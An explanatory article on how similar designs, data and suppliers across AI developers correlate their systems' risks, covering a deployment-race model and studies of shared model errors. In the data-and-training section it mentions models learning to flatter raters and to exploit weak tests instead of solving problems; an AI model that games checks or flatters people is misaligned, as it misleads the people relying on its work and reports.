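# Technological similarity among AI developers and the race to deploy

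## What do homogenization, correlation and a deployment race mean?

Companies that compete to build artificial intelligence use similar designs, training data and methods, so their systems are likely to share flaws or to be free of them together. This similarity gives each company more to gain by releasing first. A company with a safe system will probably face a rival whose system is also safe, and whichever released first keeps the larger share of customers. If the rival's system failed instead, the company would have the market to itself no matter how late it released.

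In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci proved this claim for a model of two firms. The Toulouse School of Economics issued it as a working paper in May 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research also circulates it as a discussion paper. The cleanest version of the proof assumes that testing before release catches every unsafe system. Under other assumptions, firms in the same model wait for a rival to release first. The paper is theoretical and includes no estimates from actual releases.

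### Homogenization

Choi and colleagues take the word "homogenization" from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and an early example is GPT-3. Bommasani and colleagues define homogenization as the consolidation of methods for building machine-learning systems across a wide range of applications, and they trace it through three periods. From the 1990s, one generic learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. After about 2010, deep learning let engineers use the same network architecture for many tasks instead of designing features by hand for each one. From the end of 2018, applications began to share the model itself, and almost every leading language system was an adaptation of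 BERT or one of a few others. An improvement to such a model reaches everything built on it at once, but so does a defect, which is why Bommasani and colleagues also write about single points of failure.

The same report also uses "homogenization" in a second sense, for people who meet the same judgment everywhere because every decision-maker relies on one model. A footnote in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) separates the two senses. The first is the relevant one for competition between developers, where it can be narrowed to mean that competing developers converge on the same architectures, data, training methods and suppliers. Innovation researchers describe this convergence as a loss of technological diversity. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) defines technological diversity as the degree to which different technologies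 with similar purposes coexist in a market.

The argument changes when "homogenization" refers only to rival developers. In the Stanford account, a flaw passes from one model to the products that other people build on it. Two companies that each train their own model don't pass flaws to each other this way. Choi and colleagues nevertheless cite the reliance on a few foundation models as their reason for assuming that rivals' risks are correlated, so that assumption needs a different justification. Bommasani and colleagues provide one when they argue that models trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar behavior and errors. For example, classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, often relied on the same shortcuts, such as using green grass in the background to recognize a cow. Bommasani and colleagues left how far this applies to foundation models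 as a question for research.

Some of the same researchers tested a related idea in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). Their component-sharing hypothesis was that if deployed systems share components such as training data, all of them will fail the same person more often. Sharing training data had this effect on the fairness benchmarks they used. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the developer adapted the model. Homogenization describes how companies build their systems, and is a different quantity from the tendency of those systems to fail together. It may cause them to fail together, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

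### Risk correlation

In the model, each firm's technology is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe in the period in which the firm releases it. The prior risk, λ, is the probability before any test or release that a firm's technology is unsafe, and it is the same for both firms. The risk correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the safety of one firm's technology is related to the safety of the other's. It ranges from 0, where the two are independent, to 1, where either both are safe or both are unsafe.

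ρ can be read as the probability that a single random draw makes both technologies safe or both unsafe; otherwise, each firm gets its own draw. Both are then unsafe with probability ρλ + (1 − ρ)λ², which rearranges to Choi and colleagues' expression. The table gives the probabilities of all four outcomes, with figures for a prior risk of 0.1.

| Outcome | Probability | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
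| Both safe | (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) | 0.81 | 0.882 | 0.9 |
| Only firm 1 unsafe | λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Only firm 2 unsafe | λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | λ² + ρλ(1 − λ) | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.1 |

Each firm's own risk is 0.1 in every column, which is the sum of the row in which only that firm is unsafe and the row in which both are. Correlation therefore does not make either technology more dangerous. It moves probability from the two middle rows, where only one firm is unsafe, to the top and bottom rows, where both firms are safe or both are unsafe.

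The bottom row, which people usually worry about, changes most in proportion, from 1 percent to 8.2 percent, but the argument about early release depends on the top row. A firm whose own technology is safe faces a safe rival with probability 0.9 when the risks are independent and 0.98 when ρ is 0.8. The change is small because, at a prior risk of 0.1, the rival was already very likely to be safe. At a prior risk of 0.6, the same rise in ρ more than doubles the chance that both are safe, from 0.16 to 0.352. Risks this high are well within the model's range. When a firm's loss from a catastrophe equals its gain from one period of safe operation, both firms waiting can improve their combined payoff only if λ exceeds one half.

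### The deployment race

A deployment race is a competition to release a system first. Many models of AI competition instead concern a race to develop one first. One example is the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, discussed in the literature review of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which each developer chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors similarly model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of developing artificial general intelligence first but leaves less for safety.

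In the model of Choi and colleagues, both firms already have their technology. Each decides whether to release it in the first of two periods or to spend that period testing and decide afterward. Testing detects an unsafe technology with probability β, the test precision, and never flags a safe one. Because testing doesn't repair the technology, a firm that skips it to release early knows less about its product but doesn't make the product worse. Release also reveals to the market, by the end of the period, whether the technology was safe, and a firm can withdraw one that was not.

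The reward for releasing early is the first-mover advantage. If one firm releases early, its technology proves safe, and its rival enters in the second period, the early firm keeps a share k of the market, between one half and the whole. Two firms that enter together split the market equally, so the advantage is k − ½. If k is 0.6, the early firm gains an extra tenth of the market.

Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom as a case in which both firms release in the first period although their joint profit would be highest if neither did. The joint-profit benchmark is the timing the two firms would choose if they coordinated to maximize their combined profit. A second version of the definition uses social welfare instead. Both versions are stricter than the usage common in writing on technology policy, where the term is often applied loosely. *International Races for Risky Technologies*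 (2022), for example, applies it to actors who rush to deploy risky technologies under competitive pressure. Under the stricter definition, two firms that release at once are not in a race to the bottom if the risk is low enough that they would have agreed to do so. Choi and colleagues call the opposite error insufficient entry, in which fewer firms release early than would maximize joint profit or welfare.

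In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a firm whatever its rival does. When early release is dominant for both firms, both release early, even if each knows that they would earn more if both waited. In other cases the model has two equilibria, one in which both release early and one in which neither does. If the firms would be better off jointly by waiting but both release early, Choi and colleagues call the result a FOMO-driven race, from "fear of missing out". Each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, so unlike a firm for which early release is dominant, it would wait if it were sure its rival would too.

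### Correlated risk, common hazard and similar capability

Correlated technology risk concerns whether two systems are unsafe together. A common hazard is a disaster that harms every firm, whichever one causes it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a similar rule for several laboratories, where a catastrophe at any one destroys the stake of all. Neither model contains anything like ρ, and a disaster ruins every firm whether or not their systems share a flaw.

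A common hazard and correlated technologies can push firms' behavior in opposite directions. Under a common hazard, one firm's catastrophe is also a catastrophe for its rivals. In the deployment model, a firm with a safe technology gains from its rival's catastrophe because the rival withdraws and leaves it the market. Fudenberg and Koh find that a sufficiently high hazard rules out unrestrained racing as an equilibrium, since each firm has its own profits to protect. Choi and colleagues' central result is that higher correlation makes premature release more likely. A common hazard does not guarantee restraint, though. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from the automation of machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every domain, compared with 69 months under a common rule. When full-speed development carries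 a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, competition for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference in risk.

Both features can hold at once. Suppose both firms release and a single unsafe system is enough to ruin everyone. In the table, the chance that at least one system is unsafe is 0.19 when the risks are independent and 0.118 when ρ is 0.8, so more similarity lowers the chance of ruin. If ruin requires both systems to fail, perhaps because a safe one could stand in for the other, similarity raises the chance from 0.01 to 0.082.

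Similar capability is another separate matter. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a separate variable for the gap between the two firms' capabilities, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of the safety threshold. A large model and a small one trained on the same data might share a flaw even though their abilities differ greatly. Two systems with the same exam score might also get different questions wrong.

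In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues measure how much systems' failures overlap separately from how often each system fails. They divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if systems with those error rates failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would produce. The same ratio can be calculated for whole technologies instead of decisions about people. For the two technologies in the table, it is 0.082 divided by 0.01, or 8.2. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the ratio rises from 1 to 10, while each technology's risk stays at 10 percent.

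## Why do competing developers build similar systems?

In the model of Choi and colleagues, the correlation between two firms' risks is a fixed number that neither firm controls. Actual developers have some influence over it because they choose their own designs, data and suppliers, but they often make the same choices as their rivals. Some of the reasons are practical, such as having few alternatives to the public web as a source of text. Another reason is strategic, because a company can earn more by joining its rival on a popular approach, even when trying different approaches would make it more likely that at least one of them succeeds.

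### Architecture

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) examined leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that GPT-2 (2019) has much the same structure as DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025). Between those releases, developers changed how models represent word order, reduced the memory that attention needs and adopted a more efficient function in the feed-forward step, and many of them made the same changes.

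Developers build similar systems partly because they openly copy each other. An early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed the architecture of Meta's Llama, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). In 2025 Meta released Llama 4, whose design is very similar to DeepSeek V3's, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove that Meta copied it. Moonshot AI started from DeepSeek's architecture when it designed its Kimi K2 model, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 (February 2026) uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token draws on a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them.

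The newest of these models mix borrowed and original parts. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 layers and Moonshot's own method in another 69. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Developers also differ in how they divide the work inside a model. In a mixture-of-experts design, a block contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, with nine small experts active in each mixture-of-experts block. Llama 4 Maverick uses two larger experts and alternates these blocks with ordinary ones. Google's Gemma 3 saves memory by limiting attention to a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers. *Machine individuality* (2026) compares ten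 open-weight models from seven providers, including one that combines a transformer with a state-space design, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token. The sample was chosen for variety, so it shows the range of designs but not how common each one is.

It is hard to know how much these differences matter. As Raschka points out, developers also vary their data and training methods and often document them poorly, which makes it difficult to trace a model's performance to its architecture. The comparison also leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers competing hardest, because they don't publish the full architectures. The evidence for convergence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models.

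### Data and training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Two companies that collect this text separately still get many of the same pages, and so the same popular misconceptions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, lists shared training data, tokenizers, base models and architectures as sources of homogenization.

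Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found highly correlated errors when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and suggested overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and a common architecture as causes. The study can't separate the three, but one result hints at the role of data. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters made a pattern of errors across topics that had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern, so the models could have picked up these errors from human writing. However, the comparison covers only five topics, which is too few to establish much.

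Developers also use similar methods to turn a pretrained text predictor into a product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters everywhere tend to reward flattery, every company that relies on them risks building a model that flatters. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. A model can learn to exploit a weak test instead of solving the problem, and companies that use similar tests could all build models that do this.

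Companies can also differ in post-training, since each can write its own instructions for raters and choose its own tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, publish different documents on how their models should behave. Zhipu developed a new reinforcement learning framework for GLM-5, which also uses DeepSeek's attention method.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, creates a more direct link between developers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training a small version of Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to train versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each resulting model combines one company's base model with behavior learned from another company's system. A model trained this way can learn the other model's mistakes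 along with its skills, unless someone filters out the mistakes.

Filtering may not catch everything. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This kind of transfer is therefore less of a concern between companies that each pretrain their own model, though ordinary distillation still passes on errors that appear in the outputs.

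Distillation can also happen unintentionally. People post AI-generated text on the web, and other developers collect it as training data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* calls the reuse of AI-generated content a particularly acute form of homogenization. It is hard to establish how much the leading developers deliberately train on each other's outputs. Their terms of service typically forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this has a reason not to disclose it.

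### Suppliers, tests and staff

Many developers train on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google relies largely on its own chips. Both kinds are very fast at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. Designs that depend on other operations run more slowly and cost more to try. Klinger and colleagues call this a hardware lottery, researcher Sara Hooker's term for an idea succeeding partly because it happens to suit the available hardware. Many of the main ideas in deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had GPUs originally developed for video games. Similar chips push companies toward the same family of designs, but they don't by themselves give two models the same flaws in behavior.

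Competing developers may also build similar systems because they use the same data contractors. Firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI hire people to write example answers and rate outputs, and they have worked for several competing developers. Two companies with the same contractor may get judgments from the same people. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave after Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of the contractor. Google's plan to leave suggests how much competitors had been sharing a supplier. But the contracts and the instructions to raters are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the resulting data overlaps.

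Developers also report their results on many of the same public benchmarks. Teams that keep whatever raises their scores will tend to arrive at the same methods, and they can all neglect a weakness that the tests miss. Klinger and colleagues list remedies that include new benchmarks that would show the strengths of alternative designs.

Finally, people take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021. Most of the available figures cover moves from universities into companies rather than between rival companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new AI PhD graduates go directly into industry, which means that competing companies recruit from the same pool. Universities have also become less able to supply alternatives. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), academics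 are turning to research that needs less computing power and to pretrained models that companies have released. Projects that use these models start from a company's design.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the loss of variety in AI research up to August 2020. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, and picked out the ones on AI by category and vocabulary. They then sorted the AI papers into 750 topics using a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, and dropped 193 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret.

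They used three measures of diversity. Balance is high when papers spread evenly over many topics. Weitzman diversity depends on how different the topics are from each other, regardless of how many papers each one has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two considerations. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, and it then adds up the results:

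Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is greater when the topics rarely appear in the same paper. If all research were on one topic, the sum would be zero.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, then stagnated from 2017. They also declined in some robustness tests. The word "narrowing" in the title is therefore a little stronger than the main result, which is that diversity stopped growing.

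AI research appears to be narrower at companies than at universities, but the evidence is weaker when individual organizations are compared. In Klinger and colleagues' random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. They then compared 188 organizations, allowing for how much each one published. Companies again tended to be narrower, but the estimate was more than twice its standard error in only 5 of 18 regressions. The narrowest organizations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. These universities work closely with companies, and papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. These ties and citations may let companies steer academic research, but the study didn't test for cause and effect.

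The study measures variety within a body of research, but it doesn't compare one company's research with another's. It therefore doesn't show whether competing developers work on the same topics, since two companies could each work on only a few topics and still choose different ones.

A later measurement points toward more concentration. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted keywords from 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all use. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Unlike the earlier study, this one covers all of computer science and doesn't separate companies from universities.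 AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same years, so part of the coefficient's rise may come from other researchers moving into AI. Lu and colleagues also found that new ideas, which they identify from new nouns in abstracts, appeared faster in AI than in other fields.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied AI alone, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, under 4 percent of the total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19 percent. Papers on diffusion models, a different technique best known for generating images, rose from almost none before 2021 to about 2,100 in 2025. Researchers have clearly moved toward language models, but most papers still lack that keyword. Published papers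 are also only a rough guide to what companies build, since companies can keep their methods secret.

### Economies of scale and lock-in

Developers can keep moving toward one approach even if nobody thinks it is the best. Klinger and colleagues explain this partly by economies of scale. Learning to build a new kind of system has a high initial cost, but developers can reuse that knowledge at little extra cost. A design also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because they train engineers, write software and buy equipment to suit it. For example, *Efficient Large Language Models with Zero-Shot Adjustable Acceleration* (2025) reviews models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and concludes that they follow a fairly standard blueprint, so a single tool could speed up many of them. A developer with an unusual architecture would have to manage without such tools or build its own.

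Economists call it lock-in when a design stays dominant because switching has become too expensive. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. A closer parallel for a risky technology is nuclear power, where early military demand favored light water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use. In AI, lock-in would mean that companies kept building transformers after discovering a serious weakness in them. There is no evidence so far that this has happened, but switching becomes more expensive with every investment in the current approach.

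### Why a firm joins its rival's approach

Competition can also lead developers to build similar systems, even without switching costs. Economists have studied this by treating all the research projects in an industry as a portfolio, like an investor's collection of stocks. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) analyzes firms that choose how risky their research is and how closely its outcome correlates with their rivals'. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that competing firms choose projects that are too similar from society's point of view.

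Suppose two firms compete for a prize. A popular approach works with probability 0.5, and an independent alternative works with probability 0.3. If both firms use the popular approach, it works for both or for neither. If both firms succeed, they split the prize equally, and if only one succeeds, that firm gets the whole prize.

| | Both use the popular approach | One firm switches |
|---|---|---|
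| Switching firm's expected share of the prize | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Other firm's expected share | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Chance that anyone succeeds | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If the popular approach has a 0.5 chance of working and an alternative has an independent 0.3 chance, a firm that uses the same approach as its rival has a 0.5 chance of getting half the prize, so its expected share is 0.25. If it switches to the alternative, it has a 0.15 chance of winning the whole prize, when only the alternative works, and a 0.15 chance of winning half, when both work. Its expected share is then 0.225, so the firm stays with the popular approach, even though switching would raise the chance that anyone succeeds from 0.50 to 0.65.

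The rival's expected share would rise by 0.175, from 0.25 to 0.425, which is more than the whole of this gain of 0.15, while the switching firm's share would fall by 0.025. When only the alternative works, the switching firm wins a prize that nobody would otherwise have won, so society gains as much as the firm does. But when only the popular approach works, which has a probability of 0.35, the half of the prize that the firm would have received by staying goes to the rival. This is a loss to the firm but not to society. In this example, a firm will switch only if the alternative's probability of success is above one third. For society, any independent alternative with some chance of working is better than a second attempt that can succeed only when the first one does.

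If two teams using the popular approach instead succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75, which is better than the 0.65 from two approaches. When each of those teams has a 0.5 chance of success, trying both approaches is better only if the correlation between those teams' results is above 0.4. The argument for trying both approaches is therefore strongest when a flaw lies in the approach itself and weakest when the outcome depends on how well each company carries it out.

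The number of competitors also matters. If three firms split the prize in the same way, each expects about 0.167 when all use the popular approach. A firm that switches expects 0.20, so one of the three will switch. Crowding can therefore produce some variety without policy intervention, if the alternative is reasonably promising.

Klinger and colleagues discuss more recent models with related results. Acemoglu (2011) finds that researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when maintaining an alternative would be better for society. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) find that competition causes too much investment in areas that look highly profitable. In Bryan and Lemus's (2017) model, where discoveries build on each other, firms race toward short-term gains and neglect work with larger benefits later. None of these models is specific to AI, and they concern whether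 research succeeds, not whether a system is safe. But they help explain why competitors would choose the same approach and so share its safety problems.

### Shared blame

Managers may also imitate each other to protect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who decide one after another whether to invest. Able managers receive useful information about the investment, while the others receive only noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able, so employers judge them by their results and by whether they acted like their peers.

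Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to receive the same information because they are all observing the same reality. Sometimes that information is wrong, and then they all make the same mistake. A manager who fails along with everyone else could therefore easily be able but unlucky, while one who fails alone looks more like someone who never had useful information. As a result, a manager who decides second may copy the first and ignore private information that points the other way. Scharfstein and Stein call this sharing the blame. If able managers made independent mistakes, agreeing with others would be no sign of ability, and this reason to imitate would disappear.

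This could apply to AI. A research director who spends a billion dollars on a larger transformer and gets poor results can point out that every competitor made the same bet, an excuse that isn't available to a director who spent the money on an unproven design. Similarly, a company might defend itself after an accident by saying that its safety measures were normal for the industry.

There is little direct evidence that AI developers think this way. Choi and colleagues quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who in 2023 described a fear of missing out on generative AI. But he was talking about the urge to use the technology at all, not the choice between technical approaches. Reputation can also give developers a reason to differ, since a new company may need to promise something different to attract investors and researchers away from larger rivals.

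## Do models from different developers fail together?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing, even if they come from different companies. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models, since some questions are hard for any model and some wrong answers seem plausible. There is less evidence about dangerous behavior, and it shows larger differences between models. None of these studies measures ρ, which concerns whether a company's whole technology is unsafe.

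### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers open-weight models, while Stanford's HELM also includes proprietary ones. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same answer on questions that both got wrong. Including questions that both got right would make any two accurate models look similar.

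| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if both picked a wrong answer at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four.

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the roughly 40 percent agreement on Hugging Face between models with a different company and base architecture. Someone who switches to another company's model to avoid the first one's mistakes will therefore still encounter many of them.

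The regression leaves much of the variation unexplained, especially on Hugging Face. In one case on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Similar training alone probably wouldn't produce such a close match, so some of the measured agreement between companies may come from undisclosed ties.

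The same team asked 20 models to rate how well 60 resumes fit 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the models' shared mistakes don't account for the whole difference.

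Random choice is also a weak baseline for the exam questions. If a wrong option comes from a common arithmetic slip, many models and many people will choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong models would give the same answer to a given question. They combined this with the pair's own error rates to get the agreement expected by chance, and scored each pair so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant complete agreement.

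Tieman and Markou also sorted the 703 pairs by how similarly the models wrote. They measured this by compressing the models' replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts, because a file compression program saves more space on two texts together if the texts share patterns. The pairs that wrote most alike had an average score of 0.167, and those that wrote least alike had 0.086. Even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, though the excess was only about half as large. When the pairs were sorted by the meaning of their replies instead, the scores hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. Two models can apparently express similar ideas without being especially likely to make the same mistakes.

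In N-version programming, software engineers run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority's output, which works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this with code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions from several models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, that share was below 30 percent.

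Nogueira and colleagues recount how John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program. The versions often failed on the same inputs because the programmers had read ambiguous instructions the same way or chosen similar designs. Correlated failure therefore doesn't by itself prove that two systems share data or architecture.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

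Accuracy makes it harder to compare models fairly. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90 percent of questions right. They will both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results will match on 82 percent by chance alone. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. The result is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together.

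Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities a model assigns to all the options instead of only its top choice. They applied the refined measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, divided into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared each model only with other developers' models, so that one company's closely related models wouldn't inflate the result. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

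Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for whether the models came from the same company. Their HELM regression predicts that two models of average accuracy agree on about 60 percent of the questions that both get wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74 percent.

The cause of the trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found it stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are text predictors trained to follow requests. They also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

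Part of the trend could also come from which questions strong models still get wrong. A weak model makes many scattered mistakes on easy questions, while a strong model's mistakes are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. When the key is incorrect, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error. The trend was also measured on models released by early 2025, so it may not hold for the companies' current systems.

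### Correlated forecasts

Spiro studied forecasting errors on questions from the prediction site Metaculus and found some of the highest correlations between leading developers' models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

The models' training data may have included some of the answers, because the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025 and Spiro put them to the models in 2025. Spiro flagged a question as likely leaked if all three models answered it correctly with extreme confidence, and 27.1 percent of the questions met this test. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. However, the test can't catch a question whose answer was in the training data of only one or two of the models.

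A larger problem is that the study defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters' errors on the same event are both negative or zero if it happens and both positive or zero if it doesn't, and this alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose two people choose their forecasts at random and independently, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, which is higher than any of the correlations between the three models.

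Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. But that range comes from an earlier study, not from people answering these 568 questions. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative, because all the questions in each group would have the same outcome.

The results can also vary greatly by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores several models on 62 tasks and reports one cluster of models with an average correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, or 0.09 after adjusting for question difficulty. On Spiro's questions, the corresponding figure for the two developers was 0.74.

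### The problem of hard questions

The main objection to all these measurements is that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two unrelated models take a test of 100 questions. Half are easy, and each model gets an easy question wrong with probability 0.1. The other half are hard, and each model gets a hard question wrong with probability 0.5.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
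|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected number that both get wrong | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Number predicted from the error rate alone | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 |

From the models' 30 percent error rates alone, we would expect both to be wrong on 9 questions, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. They are both wrong on 13, and the error consistency over the whole test is 0.19. But the models' errors are independent within each group of questions, so the apparent connection comes entirely from mixing the two groups.

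In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested whether accounting for question difficulty changes the measured excess agreement between models. Using HELM and Hugging Face data like that of Kim and colleagues, they applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement fell sharply. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

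Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty wasn't a major factor, because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. But comparing easy and hard questions can miss the effect of difficulty. In the example, error consistency is 0 in both groups, so the comparison would find no effect, even though difficulty produces the entire combined figure. The other studies only partly account for difficulty. Tieman and Markou allow for tempting wrong answers, but they calculate the chance that both models are wrong from overall error rates. Nogueira and colleagues analyze ordinary tests and edge cases separately, which helps if difficulty is fairly even within each category.

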